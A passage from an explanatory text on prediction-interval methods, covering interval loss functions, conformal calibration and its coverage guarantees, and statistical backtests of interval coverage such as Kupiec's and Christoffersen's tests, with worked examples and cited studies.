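They compared the Tube loss with five other methods on 12 regression datasets, using 90% intervals. A method won if it had the narrowest intervals among those with at least 90% coverage. They count nine wins for the Tube loss and three for ordinary quantile regression. But the Tube loss covered 89.3% on the yacht data, so quantile regression won there by their rule. On the 11 datasets where they report a width for the quality-driven loss, its intervals were between 1.2 and 146 times as wide as those from the Tube loss. Pearce and colleagues got narrow intervals from the same loss, so the extra width probably comes more from training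 difficulties than from the objective itself.

One of the simulated comparisons is less convincing because its reported figures don't fit the set-up. The noise was spread evenly over a range of width 2, so intervals with an average width of 1.78 can cover at most 89% of outcomes on average, but Anand and colleagues report that Tube intervals of that average width covered 95%.

In tests with recurrent networks on six time-series datasets and a 95% coverage target, the Tube loss did better than quantile regression on five and took 33% to 63% less training time. It saved time because quantile regression was run with a separate network for each quantile, although one network can output both. An extended quality-driven loss, with extra terms for point accuracy and crossed interval ends, covered only 43% of outcomes on the sunspot series and 79% on the temperature series.

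### Enforcing coverage by group

Newer losses mostly still penalise coverage over the whole batch. *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* adds to the average width a squared penalty for coverage above or below the target. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) lets the network decline to give an interval in some cases, and calculates coverage from the cases it accepts. As in the original quality-driven loss, it smooths the hits only in the coverage term. It applies the coverage penalty from the start of training, because this penalty keeps the interval's lower end below its upper end.

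A forecaster who can identify noisy periods in advance can calculate the shortfall separately for calm and noisy cases and penalise each, so that extra coverage in one group no longer offsets a shortfall in the other. In the example, this restores 90% coverage in noisy periods and makes the intervals 5% wider on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes procedures that guarantee coverage within large groups. Coverage is harder to estimate in small groups. If 5% of cases are noisy, a batch of 100 contains about five, and coverage among five cases can only be a multiple of 20%. The forecaster needs much larger batches, or batches with a higher share of noisy cases.

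## Can held-out errors guarantee the coverage of an interval?

Conformal calibration avoids the usual drop in coverage on new data by setting the interval's width from errors on data the model has not seen. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the idea in the late 1990s, and its simplest version, split conformal calibration, dates from 2002. The method works with any model and, under one assumption about the data, guarantees marginal coverage at any sample size.

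### Calibration with 99 errors

Suppose a forecaster wants 90% intervals for daily peak electricity demand. The steps are:

1. Set aside 99 past days as a calibration set and keep the rest for training.
2. Fit the model to the training days only.
3. Forecast each calibration day and record the absolute error.
4. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, say 1.8 gigawatts.
5. Issue every new forecast with a margin of 1.8 either side. A forecast of 23 gives an interval from 21.2 to 24.8.

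The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new day's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among itself and the 99 held-out errors, so it has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest. This happens exactly when it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error, which is when the outcome falls inside the interval.

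With n held-out errors, the forecaster uses the one with rank k, where k is the smallest whole number that is at least (1 − α)(n + 1). Coverage is then k/(n + 1), so

1 − α ≤ P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit assumes that no two errors are equal. Ties can raise coverage further but can't lower it below 1 − α.

The extra 1 in n + 1 matters in small samples. With 20 errors, using the 18th smallest (90% of 20) gives coverage of only 18/21, or 85.7%. The rule uses the 19th, which gives 90.5%. With eight errors or fewer, even the largest is too small for a 90% interval, so only an infinite interval meets the guarantee. A finite 99% interval needs at least 99 errors.

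The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration days, so its intervals are wide but still cover 90%. Training errors would not work, because fitting shrinks them but not the new error, which would then tend to rank too high. Holding data back leaves less for training. The original version, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration. It adds each possible value of the new outcome to the data, refits the model, and keeps the value if its error doesn't rank too high. Doing this exactly takes infinitely many fits.

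### Coverage from a single calibration set

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new outcomes. In practice, a forecaster often calibrates once and uses the same margin for many forecasts. If the 99 held-out errors happen to be small, every interval will be too narrow.

If the errors are independent, the size of this effect can be calculated. The true coverage of a margin is the probability that a new error is no larger than it. If a held-out error is used as the margin, its true coverage is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The coverage of the chosen margin therefore varies like the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. This has mean 0.9 and variance 0.9 × 0.1 / 101, which gives a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give true coverage below 85%. With 999 errors, the standard deviation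 falls to 0.95 points.

A forecaster who wants more certainty can use a higher rank. With the 94th smallest of the 99 errors, coverage is at least 90% for about 94% of calibration sets, but the intervals are wider and cover 94% on average.

### One width for every forecast

The basic method adds the same margin to every forecast. In the earlier example with two noise levels, a large calibration set gives the fixed interval of ±3.85, which is too wide in calm periods and too narrow in noisy ones. The guarantee still holds because it concerns only average coverage.

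Simm, Hoose and Beucler (2026), in *Calibrated Conformal Prediction Intervals for Microphysical Process Rates*, found the same weakness in forecasts of cloud processes, whose rates span many orders of magnitude. For the rate at which cloud droplets merge into raindrops, split conformal intervals covered about 90% of cases overall, but nearly all the small rates and far fewer than 90% of the large ones. Grouping cases by their outcome is a harsh test, since even a perfect forecaster's intervals miss mostly extreme outcomes. But intervals based on quantile regression covered close to 90% of every size group, although they were much wider on average.

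The rank argument works for any measure of error, provided the forecaster fixes it before looking at the calibration set. One way to vary the width is to divide each error by an estimate of the noise for that case. With m(x) for the forecast and s(x) for the noise estimate, the score is

|y − m(x)| / s(x)

The forecaster takes q, the 90th smallest of 99 scores, and issues the interval m(x) ± q s(x). In the example with two noise levels and correct noise estimates, q is close to 1.645, so the result is the interval set to the noise level.

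Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, prove a general version. If every outcome is a mean plus a noise level times a random term that always has the same distribution, whatever that distribution is, and the forecaster knows the mean and the noise level, then coverage is correct within any group defined by the inputs. The noise estimates can be wrong by a constant factor, because q corrects for it.

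Noise estimates that are wrong by different factors for different cases do cause coverage problems. Dewolf and colleagues simulated normal outcomes whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean, and sorted the test cases into three equal groups by estimated noise. They compared correct noise estimates with estimates that were much too large for the quietest cases, a mistake most methods made in their trials. The table shows coverage for 90% intervals.

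| Noise estimates | Intervals | Low estimated noise | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Constant width | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Correct | Scaled by noise | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| Wrong | Constant width | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Wrong | Scaled by noise | 88.6% | 89.7% | 93.1% |

The constant-width intervals are the same in both halves of the table. They seem to have perfect coverage in the third row only because the wrong noise estimates group the quietest cases with the noisiest, so overcoverage and undercoverage cancel. An evaluator who sorts cases by a poor noise estimate can therefore approve intervals that fail in truly noisy cases.

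Forecasters usually estimate the noise from the training errors, which a flexible network makes too small. The estimates are then a poor guide to errors on new data, and the intervals adapt less than they should. If the noise is constant, estimating it only adds random variation and makes the intervals wider. Forecasters often add a constant to s(x) to stabilise the method, but this makes the widths more similar. In the example with two noise levels, adding 1 to the correct values of 1 and 3 gives coverage of 96% in calm periods and 84% in noisy ones.

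### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, start from an interval that already varies with the inputs. They fit the lower and upper quantiles to the training set, and then use the calibration set to correct both ends. For an interval from L to U and an outcome y, the score is

E = max(L − y, y − U)

The score is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end of the interval, made negative if the outcome is inside. If the fitted interval for peak demand is 21 to 25 gigawatts, an outcome of 25.5 scores 0.5, an outcome of 20.2 scores 0.8, and an outcome of 24 scores −1.

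The forecaster takes the 90th smallest of 99 scores and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount. If that score is 0.4, a fitted interval of 22 to 28 becomes 21.6 to 28.4. If it is −0.3, the interval shrinks to 22.3 to 27.7. The score is negative when at least 90 of the 99 outcomes were strictly inside their intervals, so the method corrects intervals that cover too much as well as those that cover too little. A new outcome is inside the corrected interval exactly when its score is no larger than the 90th smallest, so the same rank argument applies. Forecasters can also use held-out data to relabel the quantiles of pretrained models.

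Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 public regression datasets with a 90% target. They repeated each test on 20 random splits, training on 80% of the cases and testing on the rest. Methods that needed calibration used half of the training cases for it. The table shows averages over all datasets, with widths in units of the outcome's mean absolute value.

| Method | Width, networks | Coverage, networks | Width, random forests | Coverage, random forests |
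|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 2.16 | 89.9% | 2.24 | 90.0% |
| Split conformal, scaled by noise | 1.81 | 90.0% | 1.82 | 90.0% |
| Quantile regression, uncalibrated | 1.49 | 88.5% | 2.23 | 92.6% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.1% | 1.41 | 90.3% |

Conformalized quantile regression gave narrower intervals than both split conformal methods on 10 of the 11 datasets. It also beat uncalibrated quantile regression, which was trained on twice as many cases. For the forests, part of that gain comes from tuning. Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose quantile levels that kept the calibrated forests' intervals short, but fixed the uncalibrated forests' levels at 5% and 95%. The forests' intervals covered too many cases on two datasets of Facebook comment counts, where many scores were tied.

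These are averages over all cases, so coverage could still be wrong in noisy ones. The correction adds the same amount to every interval, which can make coverage unequal between calm and noisy periods even if it was equal before. Suppose the fitted intervals in the example with two noise levels are too narrow by the same proportion, ±1.3 in calm periods and ±3.9 in noisy ones, so each covers 81%. Restoring 90% coverage overall takes a correction of 0.56 at each end. The intervals become ±1.86 in calm periods, with 94% coverage, and ±4.46 in noisy ones, with 86%. Scaling both up by the same factor would have given 90% in each. Dewolf and colleagues saw this difference in their simulations, where multiplying all the noise estimates by five did not harm intervals scaled by noise but worsened the coverage of conformalized intervals within groups.

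### Separate guarantees for the two ends

A 90% guarantee allows all the misses to fall on one side. Romano and colleagues also give a version that calibrates the ends separately. With 99 calibration cases and 5% allowed on each side, the forecaster takes the 95th smallest value of L − y to correct the lower end and the 95th smallest value of y − U to correct the upper end. Each end then has its own guarantee, and together they imply 90% coverage. In the same experiments, calibrating the ends separately raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58 for networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests, with little change in coverage.

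Cuonzo and Deliu (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees*, develop this version for cases where the two kinds of miss have different consequences. An investor may care much more about a loss below the interval than a gain above it, and a doctor watching a patient with high blood pressure after surgery worries mainly about sudden rises. The forecaster chooses a miss rate for each side, builds two one-sided intervals and keeps the range they share. An investor could allow 1% of returns below the interval and 9% above it. The 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration cases, and with exactly 99 the lower end depends entirely on the worst one.

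They also compare two scores for a one-sided interval. One sets the score to zero when the outcome is on the covered side of the fitted quantile, so calibration can only widen the interval. The other keeps negative values and gives more efficient intervals. In their simulations, calibrating each side separately brought the miss rate on each side closer to its target than ordinary two-sided intervals did. This matters most for skewed data. For data that are not exchangeable, their guarantees hold only in the long run.

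### Calibration by group

The forecaster can also run the procedure separately within groups of cases, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. In the example with two noise levels, 99 held-out errors from calm periods set the margin for calm periods, and 99 from noisy periods set the margin for noisy ones. The rank argument applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in both, even if the shape of the noise differs between them.

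Setting a separate margin for each group requires enough data in every group. If only 5% of cases are noisy, 180 calibration cases contain about nine noisy ones, the minimum for a 90% interval. Their margin is the largest of the nine errors, and coverage of noisy cases varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. If the groups are based on an inaccurate noise estimate, the guarantee holds for those groups but not for the truly noisy cases.

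Dewolf and colleagues compared the methods on six public datasets, using four kinds of model and dividing the data into three groups by estimated noise. Calibration by group kept coverage near 90% in every group. With a single calibration, or none, coverage was often far above or below 90%, and the same model could cover too much on one dataset and too little on another. They suggest plotting the distribution of the calibration scores in each group before deciding whether to calibrate by group. If the curves agree at the 90% level, a single calibration should be enough.

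### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

Using smaller and smaller groups doesn't guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input such as temperature. Without assumptions, that guarantee requires intervals of infinite expected length, a result that Cuonzo and Deliu trace to Lei and Wasserman, among others.

The proof compares two processes that can produce the same past data. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage of peak demand at every temperature, whatever process generates the data. Consider a day with a temperature of 31.42 degrees and any value of demand, however implausible, such as 5,000 gigawatts. A second process is identical to the real one except in a tiny range around 31.42 degrees, where demand is always 5,000 gigawatts. If the range is narrow enough, the past data almost certainly contain no day inside it. The two processes then produce the same data,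 so the method issues the same interval for that day under both.

To meet the guarantee under the second process, the interval must contain 5,000 at least 90% of the time, so it must contain 5,000 about as often under the real process. The same argument works for any other number, so the interval must contain each number with a probability of about 90% or more. The expected length of the interval is the integral of these probabilities over all numbers, which is infinite. Mixing enormous and empty intervals, as described earlier, would meet the guarantee if the enormous ones covered the entire number line.

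The argument does not apply to calm and noisy periods, because past data contain many of each. It also does not apply if the forecaster can rule out the second process, for example by assuming that the distribution of demand changes smoothly with temperature. Coverage at each input then depends on that assumption being right.

### When calibration cases differ from new ones

The coverage guarantee also assumes exchangeability, and marginal coverage can fail badly without it. In *PRecover 1.0*, Simm, Beucler and Hoose (2026) used conformalized quantile regression to recover the rates of cloud processes from the stored output of a weather model. For nine of the ten processes they report in detail, 90% intervals covered between 69% and nearly 100% of outcomes. The tenth was heterogeneous ice nucleation, in which airborne particles help cloud water freeze. Its intervals covered only 43% to 48%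 of outcomes, depending on the length of time over which the rate was measured.

Coverage was probably low because the calibration cases were not exchangeable with the test cases. Simm and colleagues suspect that the neural network estimated the quantiles badly, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the quantiles are. Intervals from random forests and boosted trees did no better, with coverage of 39% to 56%. Chance is not a plausible cause either, with 1.25 million calibration cases.

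The study's design gives reasons to think so. The calibration cases came from the same six simulated days in 2022 as the training data, while the test days were in 2023. The models were trained on weather very similar to that in the calibration cases, so their errors on those cases were probably too small. The rate also depends on how many particles have already triggered freezing, which the stored output doesn't include, so cases with identical inputs can have different rates on different days.

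A classifier may have made things worse. It decides whether the rate is above a tiny threshold before the quantile model issues an interval. On the test data its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, was between 0.20 and 0.39 for ice nucleation, compared with at least 0.7 for the other processes. The classifier was trained on the same days that supplied the calibration cases, so it probably raised fewer false alarms on those cases than on the test data. The true rate in a false alarm is almost zero, but the quantile model was trained only on rates above the threshold, so the lower end of its interval could easily be too high. Basic split conformal calibration gives intervals of constant width, which would often reach down to zero. This would explain why it covered 83% to 95% for the same process, although Simm and colleagues did not test the explanation.

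In their study of six other cloud processes, Simm and colleagues argued that the data were exchangeable because the weather model always computes each rate from the same formula. But a constant formula determines the outcome only when all its inputs are known, and marginal coverage also depends on the mix of inputs, which differs between stormy and quiet days. Coverage in that study was between 86% and 92%, so the assumption did little harm there.

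Successive values of a time series are rarely exchangeable. In the example with two noise levels, if all 99 calibration errors come from a calm spell, the margin is about 1.645, which covers only 42% of outcomes once a noisy spell begins. Online versions of the method adjust the interval as outcomes arrive, but they guarantee the miss rate only in the long run.

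## How do you test whether the coverage is right?

An evaluator can test intervals from any of these methods by recording I_t = 1 if the outcome in period t fell outside its interval (a miss) and I_t = 0 if it fell inside. If one-step 90% intervals have the right coverage given everything the forecaster knew, the chance of a miss is 10% in every period, whatever happened before. The chance that two forecasts in a row both miss is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the same multiplication works for any longer pattern. The I_t therefore behave like independent draws that equal 1 with probability α, which is 0.1 here.

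If the share of misses is wrong, or the misses follow a predictable pattern, then coverage given the past is wrong. But if the forecaster promised only marginal coverage, only a wrong share of misses counts against them.

### Counting the misses

If misses are independent, the standard error of the empirical coverage over n forecasts is √(α(1 − α)/n). For 90% intervals, this is 3 percentage points with 100 forecasts, 1.9 with 250 and 0.95 with 1,000. Intervals whose true coverage is 90% can therefore show empirical coverage between 84% and 96% over 100 forecasts. Measuring coverage to within one point with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 forecasts.

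Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned the count into a formal test. It compares how likely the record is at the observed miss rate with how likely it is at the nominal one. With k misses in n forecasts, the statistic is

LR = 2[k log(k / (nα)) + (n − k) log((n − k) / (n(1 − α)))]

If the coverage is right and n is large, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

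Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals miss 35 times in 250, when 25 misses are expected. The first term is 35 log 1.4 = 11.78 and the second is 215 log 0.956 = −9.77. They add up to 2.00, so LR is 4.00 and the p-value is about 0.045. If the coverage were right, a miss count at least this far from 25 would occur roughly one time in 22, so the test narrowly rejects correct coverage at the 5% level.

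With 250 forecasts, the test accepts 17 to 34 misses, or observed coverage of 86.4% to 93.2%. If a forecaster's true coverage is 87%, the test rejects only about 35% of the time. Raising that rate to 80% takes about 850 forecasts.

The test also relies on the misses being independent. In the earlier example with two noise levels, where calm and noisy spells persist, the fixed interval of ±3.85 has exactly 90% marginal coverage. But a record of 250 forecasts may contain many noisy periods or few, so the variance of the number of misses is nearly three times what it would be if the misses were independent. Kupiec's test would reject this forecaster about a quarter of the time, even though the marginal coverage is correct.

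*Tail Risk Analysis for Financial Time Series* (2024) reports a similar problem. None of its three methods for estimating a fixed quantile gave the intended 5% rejection rate. The paper recommends choosing tests to suit the purpose of the forecast. A forecaster who wants one quantile to hold over a long horizon can't be sure that misses won't cluster in crises, but next-day forecasts should pass tests of both the number of misses and their independence.

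### Do misses follow misses?

Christoffersen added a test for clustering, which compares the chance of a miss right after a miss with the chance of a miss right after a hit. Another forecaster might have exactly the promised 25 misses in 250 forecasts, but with 10 of them coming right after another miss. If the first and last outcomes were hits, the 249 pairs of consecutive forecasts divide as follows.

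| Previous forecast | Pairs | Misses | Miss rate | Misses expected at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 224 | 15 | 6.7% | 22.4 |
| Miss | 25 | 10 | 40% | 2.5 |

The test compares two models of this record. The first uses a single miss rate of 25/249 for all pairs and has a log-likelihood of −81.17. The second uses a miss rate of 6.7% after a hit and 40% after a miss, and has a log-likelihood of −71.87. Twice the difference is 18.6, which is again compared with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is about 0.00002, so the test clearly rejects the single miss rate, whereas Kupiec's statistic for the same forecaster is zero.

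Adding the two statistics gives Christoffersen's joint test of the number of misses and their independence. It has two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. Here the sum is still 18.6, so the joint test also rejects. But when only the number of misses or only their independence is wrong, the joint test can miss the fault, because the extra degree of freedom raises the critical value. If the forecaster with 35 misses had an independence statistic of 1.0, the sum would be 5.0 and the joint test would accept a record that Kupiec's test rejects. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and ES under the magnifying glass*, found this with real share returns and recommend running the separate tests.

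The independence test checks only whether a miss depends on the result of the previous forecast. In the example with two noise levels, the fixed interval misses more often after a miss than after a hit. A rough calculation suggests that the test would detect this in about 30% of records of 250 forecasts. The dependence is weak at any one lag but lasts for many lags, so a test on the first five lags together would detect it a little under half the time.

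Christoffersen's approach of looking one step back is especially unsuitable when the noise varies periodically. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied intraday returns on share-index futures and showed that the approach is inappropriate in this case. They proposed a modified version and a regression-based test.

### Predicting misses with a regression

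The dynamic quantile test, which Engle and Manganelli introduced with their CAViaR model, checks directly whether anything the forecaster knew in advance helps to predict a miss. It regresses the miss indicator, less its promised average, on past misses and on the forecast itself:

I_t − α = δ + β₁(I_{t−1} − α) + … + β_K(I_{t−K} − α) + γw_t + error

For a one-sided forecast, w_t is the forecast quantile, and for an interval it can be the width. If the coverage is right, every coefficient is zero, including the constant δ, which picks up a wrong miss rate. The test statistic is the sum of the squared fitted values divided by α(1 − α). It approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are coefficients. A regression on a constant, four past misses and the forecast has six coefficients, so the 5% critical value is 12.59.

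For the forecaster with clustered misses, a regression on the constant and the previous miss gives a fitted value of 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 for each of the 25 forecasts after a miss and 0.067 − 0.10 = −0.033 for each of the 224 after a hit. The squares of these values sum to 2.49, and dividing by 0.09 gives 27.7, which is above the critical value of 5.99. In this simple case, Pearson's chi-squared test on the observed and expected misses in the table gives the same result. Wallis (2001) recast Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which gave him exact distributions for small samples, and applied them to inflation forecasts.

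Including the forecast itself in the regression guards against the trick, described earlier, of mixing enormous and empty intervals. If the empty intervals come at random, the record usually passes both Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests. But the width predicts every miss, so the fitted values equal the actual ones, and with 25 misses in 250 forecasts the dynamic quantile statistic is 250.

The inputs can also come from outside the series. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, obtained daily results from four trading desks of a large bank, along with the loss each desk expected to exceed 1% of the time. One desk's forecasts passed every test based on its own record, but failed when the regression also included the other three desks' forecasts. Information the bank already had would therefore have helped it predict the misses.

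A miss indicator takes only two values, so ordinary regression doesn't suit it well. Berkowitz and colleagues instead use logistic regression, which keeps the predicted chance of a miss between 0 and 1, and they test coverage by comparing likelihoods.

A record of past misses also shows only whether each outcome went beyond the limit, not how extreme it was. Gordy and McNeil (2019), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, tested forecasts for ten bank trading portfolios from 2014 to 2016. For one portfolio, a count of losses beyond the 99% limit gave a p-value of 0.85, and the dynamic quantile test with four lags gave 0.27. When they replaced the past misses in that test with a measure of how far into either tail each of the last four outcomes had fallen, the p-value was 0.009. Unusually large gains and losses both signal a volatile period, but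 a record of losses beyond the limit leaves out the gains.

### Gaps between misses

Another way to look for clustering is to measure the time between one miss and the next. If misses are independent with probability α, the chance of a gap of d periods is

α(1 − α)^(d−1)

For 90% intervals, the gaps between misses should average 10 periods, and one gap in ten should be a single period long. The forecaster with clustered misses has 24 gaps, and 10 of them are one period long, compared with an expected 2.4. Some of the other gaps must be very long, since the total number of misses is right.

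The chance of a miss in the next period should be α, however long ago the last miss occurred. When misses cluster, the chance is high just after a miss and falls as time passes. In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004) fit a Weibull distribution, which allows for this decline, to the gaps between misses and test whether it fits significantly better than a constant chance. Because the gaps can have any length, the test can detect clusters in which misses come two or three periods apart, which a test on adjacent forecasts would not detect. In their simulations, it had considerably more power than earlier tests in samples of realistic size.

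However, the Weibull distribution is continuous, while the gaps between misses are whole numbers, and this matters most when gaps are short. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou found that at a 10% miss rate, the rate for a 90% interval, the Weibull test rejected correct forecasts far too often, regardless of the record's length. Berkowitz and colleagues had more success with a version that keeps the gaps discrete and lets the chance of a miss change with the time since the last one.

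Ziggel and colleagues proposed a simpler statistic in 2014, the sum of the squared gaps, which is smallest when the misses are evenly spaced and grows as they bunch together. They obtain its critical values by simulation. A test by Candelon and colleagues checks directly whether the gaps follow the distribution above. In the comparison by Argyropoulos and Panopoulou, only these two tests rejected correct forecasts at the intended rate for every miss rate and record length.

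### Several levels and both ends

A count of misses at one level doesn't show whether the two ends of an interval are right. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals miss 25 times in 250, with 20 outcomes above and 5 below. Kupiec's statistic is zero. If the interval is meant to be equal-tailed, an evaluator should expect 12.5 misses on each side and 225 hits. Pearson's statistic sums the squared difference between observed and expected counts, divided by the expected count, over the three outcomes:

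(20 − 12.5)²/12.5 + (5 − 12.5)²/12.5 + 0 = 9.0

With two degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.011, so the test rejects.

The same calculation works for any number of levels. With the 5%, 10%, 90% and 95% quantiles, for example, an evaluator can count the outcomes in each of the five ranges they define. Gordy and McNeil measured how much power a test gains from using more levels. In their simulation, losses had heavy tails (a t distribution with five degrees of freedom), but the forecaster assumed a normal distribution with the same variance. With 750 forecasts, a test on the 99% level alone rejected the normal forecasts 34% of the time, compared with 56% for Pearson's test on the 95%, 99% and 99.5% levels.

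A test that added up the misses at those three levels did much worse, at 11%. The normal distribution puts the 95% quantile too high and the 99% quantile too low, so there are too few misses at the 95% level and too many at the 99% level. These errors mostly cancel in the sum, but not in Pearson's test, which keeps the levels separate.

A forecaster may have good 90% intervals and poor 99% ones, and rejection by a joint test of several levels doesn't show which level is at fault. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (Tomlinson, Greenwood and Mucha-Kruczyński, 2022) checked forecasts for six share indices at levels from 0.25% to 15% in each tail. The Hawkes model was more reliable than the GARCH-based alternative at levels of 5% and below, so a test at a single level could have given a misleading ranking.

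### How weak the tests are

Much of the evidence on the power of these tests comes from financial risk, where the usual miss rate is 1%. Simulations commonly set tomorrow's limit at a quantile of the last 250 returns, a method banks call historical simulation. The limit adapts slowly when volatility changes, so the misses cluster, but their average rate stays close to the target.

Argyropoulos and Panopoulou simulated returns from a GARCH model 10,000 times and tested this forecaster's record. With 250 forecasts at a 1% miss rate, nearly every test rejected the forecaster only 5% to 20% of the time, not far from the 5% at which a test should reject a perfect one. One test, which covers several levels, rejected it more often, but that test also rejected correct forecasts much too often. At a 5% miss rate, the most powerful test for the number of misses rejected the forecaster up to 73% of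 the time. They suggest two years of daily forecasts at an intermediate miss rate as the best compromise between power and relevance.

Part of the problem at 1% is that there are few misses to test. Even a perfect forecaster has zero or one miss in more than a quarter of records of 250 forecasts. The first test on gaps between misses needs at least two misses, and the dynamic quantile test needs at least one. One of Gordy and McNeil's ten portfolios had no losses beyond its 99% limit in 750 days, so they couldn't compute the dynamic quantile statistic, although a test of the count alone gave a p-value of 0.006. The shortage is less severe for 90% intervals, because 250 forecasts should contain about 25 misses.

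Berkowitz and colleagues ran a similar comparison, using GARCH models fitted to the profits of the four desks. Their version of the dynamic quantile test was the most powerful overall at the 1% level, and for one desk it was the only test with reasonable power. Kupiec's test did poorly, as expected when the miss rate is about right but the timing of the misses is wrong. Gordy and McNeil found the same with 750 forecasts. When they simulated the dependence that comes from ignoring changes in volatility, a test of the number of misses rejected 10.8% of the time, compared with 21.7% to 32.6% for tests that used past data.

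Some of the extra rejections from the ordinary dynamic quantile test are false alarms. In Gordy and McNeil's simulations, the test rejected correct forecasts far too often at the 99% level. A short calculation suggests this is because a single pair of nearby misses can trigger a rejection. A perfect forecaster with seven misses in 750 periods has about a one-in-five chance that two of them fall within four periods of each other. One such pair raises the four-lag statistic to about 13, above the 5% critical value of 11.07.

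This weakens a result in *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), which tested 1% loss limits for share returns over 572 days. The dynamic quantile test rejected the larger of two models with a p-value of 0.017, while Christoffersen's joint test gave 0.137. The paper attributes the difference to the joint test's low power, which was only 42.6% in its simulations when a miss raised the chance of another by about 20 percentage points. But a correct model would have about six misses in 572 days, so two misses that fell close together by chance could also explain the rejection.

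Simulated critical values remove most of this problem. Berkowitz and colleagues generate 9,999 sequences in which misses occur independently with probability α, compute the statistic for each, and count how many of these statistics are at least as large as the real one. If there are 199, the p-value is (199 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.02. The method works for short records because the distribution of the misses is completely known when the coverage is right. With it, they rejected the forecasts of three of the four desks at the 10% level. One of these desks had a single miss in more than 600 days, when about six were expected, so its limits were too cautious.

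With power this low, a test that doesn't reject is weak evidence that the coverage is right. A confidence interval shows the range of true coverage that is consistent with the data. For 25 independent misses in 250 forecasts, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 93%, which includes the promised 90% but also 87%. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou tested a historical-simulation forecaster on S&P 500 returns between 2011 and 2014. With 1,000 forecasts, most tests that took account of timing rejected it. With only the last 250, almost none of the tests rejected it at the most extreme levels.

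### Forecasts that overlap

Misses from correct intervals should be independent when forecasts are one step ahead, but not necessarily when they are further ahead. Suppose a series is a random walk with constant, known noise, and a forecaster issues a perfect 90% interval every day for the value ten days later. Forecasts issued on consecutive days share nine of the ten daily changes that decide whether they miss, so after one miss, the next day's forecast has about a 65% chance of missing too.

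A test for independence would nearly always reject this perfect forecaster. The count of misses is also unreliable, because the standard error of coverage over 250 such forecasts is 4.2 percentage points instead of 1.9, about the same as for 50 independent forecasts. Kupiec's test, which uses only that count, would reject the forecaster nearly 40% of the time.

Keeping only every tenth forecast leaves 25, so a better option is to make ten series, the first from days 1, 11, 21 and so on, and test each one at a tenth of the intended significance level. This Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. The evaluator can also keep all the forecasts and compute a standard error that allows for correlation between misses up to nine days apart. In the regression test, the past misses should then start at lag ten, because the outcomes of more recent forecasts weren't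 known when the forecaster issued the new one.

### Many series

False rejections also accumulate when an evaluator tests many series. If 100 perfect forecasters are tested at the 5% level, about five will fail, and the chance that at least one fails is over 99% when the series are independent. The Bonferroni correction again limits the chance of any false rejection, but reduces power further. With 100 series of 250 forecasts each, Kupiec's test would need 43 misses instead of 35 to reject a single series, which means coverage below 83%.

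Pooling all the series gives a precise estimate of average coverage but hides differences between series. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) forecasts births per woman in 144 countries and territories over fifteen years, starting from 1995, 2000 and 2006. On average, its neural network's 95% intervals contained close to 95% of the observations. But they contained every observation in 57% of the populations, and fewer than 80% of the observations in 6% of them.

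Each population has 45 observations. If misses were independent, correct intervals would contain every observation in only about 10% of populations, and almost no population would have coverage below 80%. But fertility changes slowly, so a country that leaves its interval tends to stay outside it for years. If the fifteen years after each starting date either all fell inside their intervals or all missed, correct intervals would contain every observation in 86% of populations and two-thirds or less in the other 14%. The actual figures lie between these extremes, so the uneven coverage doesn't prove that the intervals are wrong for particular countries.

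Ciganda and colleagues also warn that the forecast periods overlap and that countries in a region share influences. A model that does not predict a regional decline will be wrong for several countries at once, so tests that treat the countries as independent overstate the evidence. They therefore judge differences between models by their size and by whether they have the same direction for all three starting dates.

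Grouping the series by something known in advance can reveal faults that neither the average coverage nor its spread across countries shows. The United Nations' fertility model, which Ciganda and colleagues used for comparison, also had average coverage close to nominal. But among populations that started with 1.5 to 2.1 births per woman, 19.6% of observations fell below its 80% intervals, almost twice the expected 10%, and by the last five years the intervals covered only about 63% of observations.

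## What goes wrong when the noise level changes?

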